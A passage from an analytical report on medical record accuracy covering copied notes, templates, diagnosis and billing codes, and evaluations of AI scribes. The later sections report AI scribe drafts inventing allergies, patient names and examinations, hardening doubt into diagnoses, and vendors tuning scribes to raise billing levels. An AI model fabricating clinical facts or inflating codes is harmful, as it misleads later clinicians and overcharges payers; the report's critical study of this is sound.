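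These results cannot sensibly be averaged into one human error rate, because Berdahl and colleagues counted body systems, Treloar and colleagues counted points of discussion, and Michael Weiner and colleagues counted whole notes. A fair test of an AI scribe has to apply the same scoring method to AI-written and human-written notes from comparable encounters.

### Errors in the notes used as answer keys

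Some tests of AI scribes score the AI draft by how well it matches a clinician's note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked how good these reference notes are. They had a language model compare 98 notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. The two collections are PriMock57, which contains recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench, which contains US outpatient encounters.

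All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. The table lists all discrepancies by type, with the material ones in brackets.

| Type of discrepancy | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 574 (310) | 356 (185) |
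| Error | 195 (139) | 98 (57) |
| Unsupported statement | 154 (60) | 193 (42) |
| Hardened uncertainty | 107 (57) | 56 (36) |

In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. The audit counted 163 cases like this, so even without AI, clinicians were recording uncertain statements as definite. A draft that kept the "I think" would be closer to the consultation than the reference note is, but it could score lower because it differs from that note.

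The finding that every note failed is weaker than it looks, because a single model did the auditing and applied a strict standard. PriMock57's notes are also deliberately terse, which inflates the count of missing facts. The method does seem good at finding facts. In a separate check, it recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for consultations they wrote themselves, but it also produced about 42 required facts per consultation where they had listed 24. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the transcript. The errors and hardened statements probably deserve more weight than the missing facts, because keeping a note short does not justify a wrong dose or false certainty.

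### How much text clinicians reuse

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed more than 104 million notes from 2015 to 2020 on nearly two million adult patients at Penn Medicine, a US health system. A program moved through each note one word at a time, checked whether each run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record, and marked all ten as duplicates if it had.

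Duplicated text made up 50.1% of all words in the notes. Slightly more than half of it came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from other authors' notes. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection began in 2015 and the earliest notes had little earlier text to match.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) gives a more dependable trend because it compares each note only with the same author's previous note on the same patient. At a medical centre in Oregon, the median outpatient note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

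The Oregon software also tracked how text had entered the notes. In 2018, clinicians or their assistants typed 29.4% of the average note, copied 14.7% and inserted 55.9% from templates. Wang and colleagues (2017) found a different mix in more than 26,000 hospital notes. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier, 2022) reports that physicians had typed 18% of the text in those notes, copied 46% and imported 35% from other parts of the record, such as lists of test results. Hospital doctors write a new note on the same patient every day, which probably explains why they copy more than doctors in outpatient clinics.

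These percentages measure repeated text, not errors. Suppose a doctor copies a 200-word note and changes one word in the middle, from "worse" to "better". The Penn program would count 199 words as duplicates, even though the note could be entirely accurate and contain the most important news of the day. A note typed from scratch could score zero even if the doctor invented the examination. The program also misses paraphrased repetition, and it can't tell whether matching text was copied from a colleague or came from a template they both use.

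### How a template records an examination nobody did

Berdahl and colleagues did not trace how unsupported text got into the emergency notes, but templates are a likely source. A template is a block of standard text that someone in the department wrote in advance, often with a normal finding for each part of the body. When a clinician selects the template, the software puts that text into the note.

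Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain example had used a pre-filled template. The note would contain a sentence such as "abdomen soft, no tenderness" before the doctor had touched the patient. The doctor presses on the man's ribs, changes the line about the chest and runs out of time before examining the abdomen. Because deleting the line about the abdomen takes slightly more effort than leaving it, it stays in the signed note, and later readers can't tell it from a real finding.

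Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues describe the same problem in neurology, where long pre-completed templates can mark parts of the nervous system as normal when nobody has tested them. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes notes of 18 to 20 pages for fairly minor problems and warns doctors about leftover text: "If it wasn't done, but was recorded, it's fraud."

Payment rules help explain why anyone would write such a template. From 1995, US payments depended partly on how many elements of the history and examination a doctor documented. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a surgical care provider and a sociologist spent about 100 hours observing emergency surgery teams at a US teaching hospital. One surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less". Another had gone through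 the financial and legal requirements and built the team's standard templates to try to satisfy them all. The templates gave the skin examination its own heading because, the surgeon said, it would not count otherwise.

The US government dropped the counting rules for outpatient visits in 2021 and planned to do the same for hospital care in 2023. When Lee and colleagues did their fieldwork in late 2024 and early 2025, some surgeons still wrongly believed they had to document by body system. Changing the payment rules evidently does not remove the templates people wrote to satisfy the old ones.

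Prewritten headings are less of a problem than prewritten answers. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which residents wrote shorter and better notes after getting a standardized template and some teaching. Researchers in this area advise limiting automatically imported data and using prompts that the doctor has to answer.

### How copying keeps a removed feeding tube in place

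During the surgery fieldwork, an observer asked a resident about a feeding tube that staff had already removed. The resident had recorded the removal in the assessment and plan, but text the resident had copied from the previous day's note still showed the tube in place. The resident explained that checking and editing the copied text every time was "quite tedious".

The copied statement was presumably true when somebody first wrote it. It became false when the tube came out, and the resident updated one part of the note but not the other. If the next day's author copies that note, both statements appear again under a new date. After a week of this, a reader may find seven notes that record the tube as still in the patient, which look like separate observations but all come from one.

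People who notice such an error don't always correct it. A surgeon told Lee and colleagues about a note recording that a wound had been "closed with staples". The surgeon never uses staples on skin and knew this was false, but was too busy to correct it and did not tell the note's author. Lee and colleagues found that surgeons who usually edited their notes carefully were less careful on busy shifts. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that an error can be copied so many times that it becomes impossible to correct.

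Copying may also explain one of the mistakes on the Australian ward rounds. A doctor told a patient that the previous day's procedure had gone well, but the note listed the patient as due to have it that day. Treloar and colleagues suggest copying, interruptions and misunderstandings as possible causes of inaccurate notes, but they did not trace individual errors.

The feeding-tube note at least contradicted itself, so a reader had reason to question it. Software that made the note consistent would remove that clue and might keep the wrong version.

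### How long notes hide new information

Rule and colleagues' medians allow a rough estimate of how much new and repeated text a typical note contained. For 2009, a 401-word note with 47.9% repeated text contains about 210 new words and 190 repeated ones. For 2018, a 642-word note with 58.8% repeated text contains about 265 new words and 375 repeated ones. The typical note in 2018 therefore probably contained slightly more new text, but the reader had to get through nearly twice as much repetition to find it.

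The new text in a note is not always easy to find. In the surgery study, a resident looked for a patient's medical history at the end of two notes, did not find it, and gave up for the time being. One surgeon scrolled through a long list of tests and events in an intensive care note and found no assessment or plan at the end. A nurse practitioner assumed that nobody would read the whole note and took more care over the spoken presentation on rounds. That may work well for the team in the room, but it leaves less information for anyone who reviews the case later.

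A changed symptom or a doubtful remark can be especially easy to miss when it takes up only one sentence and the sentences around it are identical to yesterday's. Unlike an omitted detail, it is still in the record, so a careful reader or a program that highlights differences between notes could find it.

### Whether copied text leads to diagnostic errors

The evidence that copied notes contain mistakes is stronger than the evidence that those mistakes harm patients. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a review, cites a hospital audit in which 92.7% of residents' progress notes contained copied text, and 58% of the notes with copied text had documentation errors. These figures do not show that copying caused the errors, because the audit had few notes without copied text for comparison. A documentation error is also not necessarily a wrong diagnosis.

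Rule and colleagues cite several earlier studies as evidence that copying spreads outdated information and contributes to diagnostic errors. Neither their study nor Treloar and colleagues' followed what happened to patients. Harm could occur when a doctor copies an early diagnosis, the next doctor takes it as settled, and a new symptom recorded further down, which should have reopened the question, goes unnoticed. How often this happens is unclear, and it can't be determined from the amount of duplicated text in a hospital's records.

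### Why clinicians copy anyway

Steinkamp and colleagues think that copying is a rational response to badly designed software. Most record systems require a separate note for each encounter and each author, even when most of the facts have not changed. A doctor who wants colleagues to see a patient's penicillin allergy, for example, has good reason to copy it into the latest note. *Copy-Pasting in Patients' Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)* (2023) cites a survey of physicians in which 80% said copying had improved the documentation of patients' hospital stays and 82% wanted it to continue.

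Without copying, the same information would be scattered over many notes. Steinkamp and colleagues measured how scattered information is by counting the notes a clinician would have to open to read 500 new words. Telephone notes contain little duplicated text but average only 42 new words each, so a reader would need about twelve of them. An admission note averages 798 new words, so one would be enough. A hospital that simply banned copying could therefore make important facts harder to find.

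This is a good argument against a ban on copying, but it does not show that current copying is safe. Copying can be widespread because it helps patients, saves time or, people think, helps with billing, and the surgeons gave the last two reasons. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit in place, with the software keeping every earlier version. A later reviewer could then see who changed "tube in place" to "tube removed", and when.

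Operative notes contain little duplication and keep the information together, because a surgeon writes a long account of one event and rarely updates it. On one round in the surgery study, a resident reported that a patient had a perforation in the cecum, the first part of the large bowel. The senior surgeon checked the operative note and found that the perforation was in the small bowel.

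## Billing and diagnosis codes compared with clinical reality

The surgeon on that round could correct the resident because the operative note was there to check. An insurer processing a claim or a researcher studying millions of patients often has only the codes. US insurers also base payments on those codes, so more severe codes may mean that patients are sicker, that doctors are writing more down, or that a hospital is exaggerating.

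### How a coder turns a note into codes

Coders in the US follow CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026). A coder looks up the doctor's term in an alphabetical index, checks the code in a structured list and picks the most specific one that the record supports. The doctor's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, and coders do not have to check it against clinical criteria. A code can therefore be correct under the rules even if the patient does not have the disease.

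Coders must take the diagnosis from the clinician who is legally accountable for it. They may take certain other details from other staff, such as body mass index, the stage of a pressure ulcer or a patient's housing problems, but not a nurse's doubt about the diagnosis. If entries in the record conflict, the coder asks the responsible clinician to resolve the conflict, and the claim then includes the clinician's answer but not the disagreement.

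Coding preserves anomalies slightly better. Coders normally leave out symptoms that routinely accompany a disease, but under the rules they should add symptoms that do not. In the chest-pain example, if the note had mentioned the jaw ache, a coder could have given it its own code alongside the one for muscle strain. The argument about the sofa could not have been coded, because diagnosis codes don't record who reported a symptom or who disputed it.

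Hospital claims have a flag for doubt about whether a condition was already present when the patient was admitted, but no general equivalent for doubt about whether the patient has the condition at all.

### Two rules for a possible diagnosis

Doctors often send patients home with a diagnosis that is only "probable" or "suspected". For outpatient visits, the rules forbid coders to report such a diagnosis, so they report the symptom or abnormal finding instead. For hospital admissions, if the diagnosis is still uncertain at discharge, coders generally report the condition as if it existed. The rationale is that hospitals provide much the same tests, observation and early treatment for a suspected condition as for a confirmed one. Exceptions include HIV, which coders report only in confirmed cases.

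Suppose the man with chest pain lives in the US. The table shows what a coder would report for a clinic visit and for a hospital stay of a few days.

| Diagnosis in the note | Code after a clinic visit | Code after a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, cause unclear | Chest pain | Chest pain |
| Chest pain, possible angina | Chest pain | Angina |
| Angina | Angina | Angina |

Researchers can't use clinic codes to find patients whose doctors suspected angina, because the outpatient rule leaves out suspected diagnoses. Under the inpatient rule, suspected angina is coded as if it were confirmed, so hospital codes don't distinguish suspected cases from confirmed ones. A researcher who combined both sets of codes might also date the man's angina from his hospital stay, although his family doctor had suspected it two months earlier.

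These rules determine whether hardening by an AI scribe affects the claim. If the draft changes "possible angina" to "angina" and the doctor signs it, the clinic's code changes from a symptom to a disease, but the hospital's code stays the same because the coder would have reported angina anyway. Outpatient care is a typical setting for all four scribes listed in *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025), so many scribes are used where omitting "possible" can change the code.

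### Sepsis codes compared with patients' charts

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, is a good test of diagnosis codes because doctors can also look for it in laboratory results and treatments. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) used records from 409 hospitals and counted a patient as having sepsis if the EHR showed a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (or fewer if the patient died or left first) and signs of a failing organ. To check the method, physicians read the full records of 510 admissions without knowing which codes the patients had.

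The explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock identified 32.3% of the cases that the physicians found, close to the 34% in the study of Veterans hospitals. The clinical criteria identified 69.7%. About three in four patients with an explicit code had sepsis, similar to the proportion among patients who met the clinical criteria. A broader method, which also accepted any combination of an infection code and an organ failure code, identified 66.0% of cases, but fewer than a third of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

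The codes also produced misleading trends, which are more worrying than the missed cases. Between 2009 and 2014, the rate of coded sepsis rose by 10.3% a year, or about 63% over five years, while the rate based on clinical criteria hardly changed. Mortality among patients with sepsis codes fell by 7.0% a year, but the combined rate of death and discharge to hospice among patients who met the clinical criteria did not fall significantly. Someone with only the codes would have concluded that sepsis was quickly becoming more common and that hospitals were getting much better at treating it.

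Rhee and colleagues think hospitals were recognizing and coding more sepsis cases, including milder ones. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, so some of the apparent increase in disease came from better coding.

Clinical data have a similar weakness, because they depend on which tests doctors order. When Rhee and colleagues added blood lactate to their criteria, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year, probably because doctors were measuring lactate more often. Their criteria also missed about 30% of cases, and about 30% of the patients who met them did not have sepsis. Still, other researchers studying a different group of US patients also found that codes missed many cases, more than 40% under every definition (*Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria*).

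A case can lack the right code because the doctor never named the disease or because the coder did not report it. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, separated these causes by reviewing 10,334 patient charts from ten German hospitals, which included 1,310 cases of severe sepsis. After adjusting for how they sampled the charts, they estimated that 49.8% of cases had the word "sepsis" in the chart and 30.7% had the correct code.

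For every 1,000 patients with severe sepsis, about 498 had charts that named it, and coders reported 280 of these. Of the other 502, coders reported only about 28. Roughly two-thirds of the unreported cases were therefore lost before coding began, because nobody had named the condition in the chart. The charts still contained the facts that reviewers used to identify these cases. A scribe that prompted doctors to name what they were treating could make the codes more accurate, but it would also increase the number of severe diagnoses on claims.

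### Language models that assign codes

Better coding software could catch some of the cases that coders miss even though the doctor named the condition. GAO cites a developer's claim that its software assigned codes with more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system, but warns that few independent studies exist.

Human coders make mistakes and disagree with one another. They choose from more than 70,000 US codes, and a discharge summary often exceeds 2,000 words. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, published in June 2026, cites studies in which agreement between coders fell as low as 60–80% in complex cases, and error rates ranged from 3% to 30%.

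Language models do well at the simplest kind of medical coding. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (February 2026) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, each with a shortlist of possible primary care codes from a search engine. Twenty-eight models had an F-measure above 0.8, and ten of those were above 0.85. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best, and stronger models have appeared since. However, the models did not have to find the diagnosis in a long note or work out whether the doctor was sure of it.

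Coding whole notes is harder to score. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) tested models from the Claude, Llama and Mistral families, and counted both exact matches and near misses, which are wrong codes from the right branch of the classification. A near miss may be good enough for counting cases of diabetes, but the wrong subtype can change what an insurer pays.

Both tests compared the software's codes with reference codes for the same text, so neither could detect doubt that a scribe had already removed from it.

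### Visit levels at health systems with AI scribes

US doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, depending on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Hospitals usually receive a fixed payment per admission, set by the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), and a recorded complication can move the patient into a group with a higher payment. Coding intensity, which is how severe or complex billing and diagnosis codes make patients and visits appear, was rising before hospitals had generative AI. A study covering 2012 to 2016 found that hospitals were coding more complications and receiving more money without a matching increase in severity of disease.

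Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* analyzed claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points, depending on the system. For established patients, it rose by 7.4 to 11.8 points.

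These numbers are weak evidence about scribes. The study had no comparison group, and the period it covered began years before most of the scribe adoption. The 2021 change in the billing rules came halfway through that period. Visit levels were also rising in US physician offices generally. An earlier analysis by Trilliant Health found that the share of established-patient visits billed at the second-highest level grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without scribes.

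Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom began using a scribe. They measured relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses to price medical services. For each measure, they compared the change among adopters with the change among other physicians over the same weeks, which cancels out any trend that affects both groups equally, such as a gradual response to new billing rules.

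Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than expected from the comparison, worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 prices. UCSF reports this as a 5.8% increase. Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, which is extra work rather than higher coding intensity.

The increase per visit was only 0.04 RVUs. For a physician with 20 visits a week, that adds up to 0.8 RVUs, less than half of the total gain. This calculation is rough because the per-visit figure excludes some visits that involved more than one clinician, but it suggests that much of the extra income came from additional visits. Physicians also chose whether to use the scribe, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the comparison could not adjust for.

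Holmgren and colleagues found no change in the share of claims that insurers denied. This offers limited reassurance about the coding, because an insurer that questions a claim asks for the note, which the scribe drafted. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more services or accurate coding rather than upcoding (billing for more than the care justifies).

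The balance between visits and intensity may differ elsewhere. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* describes another US health system where RVUs rose immediately but the number of daily appointments did not change. A clinician there suggested that scribe users could handle complex patients more efficiently and provide more services, such as tests and referrals.

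### Anaemia after childbirth

The insurers' main evidence comes from hospital claims. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed commercial claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US health insurers. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

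They then looked at a code for anaemia caused by acute blood loss, which can increase the payment for a maternity admission. They grouped hospitals by how much their use of this code had grown and compared that growth with their use of blood transfusions, a common treatment for severe cases.

| Share of maternity admissions | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
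|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the code grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The anaemia columns differ partly because Wennberg and colleagues sorted the hospitals by growth in that same code. The transfusion columns are more informative. Wennberg and colleagues call these rates relatively flat, although the rate in the high-growth hospitals rose by half from a low starting point. That rise of 0.4 transfusions per 100 admissions is too small to account for 8.3 extra diagnoses.

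Transfusion is a crude test of whether a diagnosis is right. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or observation alone. The data support this, since even the hospitals whose coding barely changed recorded about seven anaemia codes for every transfusion.

The high-growth hospitals began with five codes per transfusion and ended with ten. Their coded anaemia rate started at about half that of other hospitals, which is consistent with under-coding. Catching up would have raised the rate to about 8%, but it reached 12.3%. Either the other hospitals still under-code, or the high-growth hospitals have more patients with anaemia, or some of the new codes are unjustified.

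One insurer reviewed patients' charts at a hospital system where this code had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met established clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of over-coding in the report because the insurer compared the codes with patients' records. But the insurer had an interest in the result and chose an extreme case, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for other hospitals. Many of the codes may also have been valid under the coding rules, which require only the doctor's statement.

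Wennberg and colleagues also did not measure which hospitals used AI, but inferred its role from timing, surveys and companies' announcements. BCBSA's press release was bolder, quoting an executive who said the patterns "point to AI‑enabled coding". HFMA reports an estimated total of $2.3 billion in additional inpatient and outpatient spending. For inpatient care, the method compares actual costs with what they would have been if the mix of complex and simple cases had stayed the same, so it would also count any increase caused by patients actually being sicker.

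### What insurers and hospitals stand to gain

BCBSA's members pay these claims, so they save money if others accept that the codes exaggerate how sick patients are. Hospitals receive the payments, and their trade association, the American Hospital Association (AHA), calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and argues that patients are older and sicker. Its evidence includes a 5% rise in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, between 2019 and 2024. But that index is an average of DRG payment weights, which depend on the codes, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

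Trilliant Health suspects that doctors used to under-code, either because their notes were incomplete or because they feared accusations of fraud. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, concedes in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that there is no hard evidence either way. She also says that the company's main customers are generally hospitals and health systems.

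Under-coding is plausible because human-written notes leave out many of the problems that patients raise, and the German charts often did not name sepsis. Scribes also seem to increase the number of documented diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a Texas cancer practice where that number rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe.

Trilliant Health's argument against fraud is less convincing. The company says that the software follows fixed rules, and that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy between software companies or between doctors at unrelated health systems. But judging the complexity of a decision is not mechanical, and companies can all lean towards higher codes without conspiring if their customers reward it. Wennberg and colleagues cite one company that advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) describes how companies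 that first promised to save doctors time now also market scribes for their potential to raise revenue. Oakes says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the outcome depends on how the tools are tuned.

In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers more for members who appear sicker, so the insurers gain from additional diagnosis codes. AHA cites a government advisory commission's estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. But the same companies gain from lower codes when they pay doctors per visit. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began reducing many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them.

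Insurers and care providers at a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that coding intensity had risen, especially in 2025. They disagree about whether the care justifies the increase. The institute's director told Axios that good data for 2025 did not yet exist.

### What recordings would add to claims

Suppose a clinic bills 40 of every 100 visits at a high level before it adopts an AI scribe and 50 afterwards. If 50 visits deserved the higher level both before and after, the scribe has corrected under-coding. If only 40 did, the clinic now overcharges for ten. The claims are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not reveal which is true. Rhee and colleagues needed laboratory results and treatment records as well as codes to show that sepsis itself was not becoming more common.

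For AI scribes, a recording of the visit would be the most useful addition. In each row of this invented example, a clinic sends the insurer the same code for angina.

| What the doctor said | Signed note | Code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have angina" | Angina | Angina | The note and code match the visit |
| "It could be angina" | Angina | Angina | The note hardened a doubt |
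| "It could be angina" | Possible angina | Angina | The coder or software broke the outpatient rule |
| Nothing about angina | Angina | Angina | The diagnosis was invented or came from elsewhere in the chart |

An auditor with the note and the code could detect only the coding error in the third row. With the recording, the auditor could also detect the problem in the second row and would have reason to check the fourth against the patient's chart, which might settle it. Some diagnoses require further evidence, such as blood results for anaemia.

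Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare audio with signed notes. To test the under-coding theory, auditors would also have to record visits where doctors write their own notes, and compare those notes with the audio. If the notes often omit conditions that the doctor assessed during the visit, the hospitals have a good case that their earlier bills were too low. Trilliant Health also favours audits and says the digital records for them already exist, but GAO warns that some tools may not keep the recordings.

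## Tests of AI scribes on recorded and scripted consultations

An auditor who has only a signed note and a code cannot tell whether the note matches the visit. Researchers who test AI scribes can check this. They record a consultation, usually with an actor as the patient, or read one aloud from a script, then compare the software's draft with what people said. In most of these tests no clinician edits the draft, so the results apply to drafts, not signed notes.

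Fox and colleagues published the most detailed test of this kind in August 2026, and also audited the human-written reference notes. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. That percentage depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged, so the errors themselves are more informative about what a later reader would miss.

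### How Fox and colleagues found the errors

Most of the consultations came from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, two public collections that also supplied the reference notes. Fox and colleagues wrote another 40 scenarios and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Two products worked from replayed audio. The third worked from transcripts and wrote each note in two formats, so it produced half of the notes.

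A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, read every note against its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven readings it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of the 5,898 candidates. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if they were in doubt or could defend the note at all, for instance as a paraphrase or a reasonable inference. They agreed on rejecting 4,663 candidates and accepting 423. A third model settled the remaining 812 and accepted 195, which made 618 verified findings. Several readings could pick up the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method,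 which matched similar descriptions, gave between 352 and 529.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors, which suggests that 31.3% is too low. But they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept anything that came with a quotation.

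None of the products had access to a patient record. A scribe connected to a hospital's EHR would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit, so the test may exaggerate how often scribes get these wrong. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The rate was 43.4% for the PriMock57 consultations and 18.3% for the scenarios with planted details, so the planted details did not inflate the result.

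The research team builds commercial evaluation tools at Composo, so it benefits if people believe that scribes need careful evaluation. In its favour, it published every finding with the supporting words from the transcript. But it withheld the drafts and the product names, so outsiders can check what was said in each consultation but not what the scribe wrote.

### What the drafts got wrong

The table lists the groups of errors that matter most to a later reader. The number of consultations is a better guide than the number of findings to how widespread an error was, because one mistake could produce several findings.

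| Error in the draft | Findings | Consultations | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | 3 |
| Patient's name or sex invented | 93 | 34 | 3 |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | 1 |
| "Yesterday" or similar turned into an exact date | 44 | 17 | 2 |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | 2 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 3 |
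| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had examined the patient. In one of these consultations, the clinician said aloud that they would normally do an examination at this point but couldn't. The draft still had a physical examination section, which described the rash. Presumably the software had an examination heading to fill and moved the patient's description there.

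The observers in the two emergency departments found that doctors also document examinations nobody did. But a template inserts the same normal finding for every patient, so an experienced reader may learn to distrust it. The telephone drafts contained details specific to the patient, which makes them look more like a doctor's own observations. A safety reviewer would then assume that a trained person had looked at the rash, when the only evidence was the patient's description.

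In one of the scripted consultations, the doctor still had to arrange an ECG with reception, but a draft recorded it as done in the clinic that day, like the "ECG performed" in the invented chest-pain draft. In another, the doctor and patient discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and the draft listed both as prescriptions. Errors like these could lead the next doctor to skip a test that the patient still needs, but they are fairly easy to catch later because the EHR would have no ECG result and the pharmacy no record of a second antibiotic.

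The error about the retracted splint is harder to catch. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Drafts from two products recorded the thumb spica as applied. They had not invented the splint, but had kept the clinician's first statement and left out the correction. Kuhn lists this among the predictable faults of scribes. Fox and colleagues found it in only one consultation, so they could not estimate how often it happens. In some of the drafts, the plan contradicted the line about the splint, which would give a careful reader a reason to ask.

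Replacing "yesterday" with a date can help someone who reads the note a year later, but the scribes sometimes inferred more than the patient's words supported. One patient said a problem had started "last December", and a draft recorded December 2025, although this conflicted with the age the patient had given. A later reader would see no sign that the software had inferred the date.

One product often left out the working diagnosis. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the draft included the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis. A safety reviewer could guess the diagnosis, but a coder is not allowed to guess and would have to code the symptoms. The fault appeared in both of this product's note formats and in neither of the other products, so it probably comes from the product's design and may be easy to fix.

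The invented allergy is the most dangerous example. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. One draft recorded an allergy to aspirin, an early treatment for a suspected heart attack. The next doctor to read that draft would have reason to withhold aspirin, but would have known to ask about allergies if the draft had said "answer unclear". When another patient's name was inaudible, the draft called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products marked something as unclear, so it isn't known whether they usually guess.

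*Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a Veterans Health Administration (VHA) simulation centre, where 16 specialists saw actors playing patients while two AI scribes listened. One of the doctors noticed a similar problem in a draft that listed allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them.

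### Omissions in earlier tests

Omissions were by far the most common error in earlier tests, but they made up only 23.1% of the verified findings in the 2026 audit.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a resident read the doctor's part with one of two commercial scribes running, and the resident then checked the draft note for errors. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often included irrelevant or misplaced text.

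For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and one free one. They graded the drafts against a checklist of facts that two experts thought each note should contain. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free scribe did much worse than the others, with 46.1% of the facts missing or wrong.

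Some of the missing facts were unusual and important. Two of the five products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the doctor noted that the patient was lethargic, which can mean the condition is affecting the brain. One draft omitted the lethargy, and another described the patient as alert.

Rewriting can add doubt as well as remove it, and the most serious error made a firm plan tentative. A doctor decided to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and start a named antibiotic. In the free product's draft, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics if tests confirmed an infection. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) had reported nearly the same error in a pneumonia case, where ChatGPT-4, an older general-purpose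 model, worked from transcripts.

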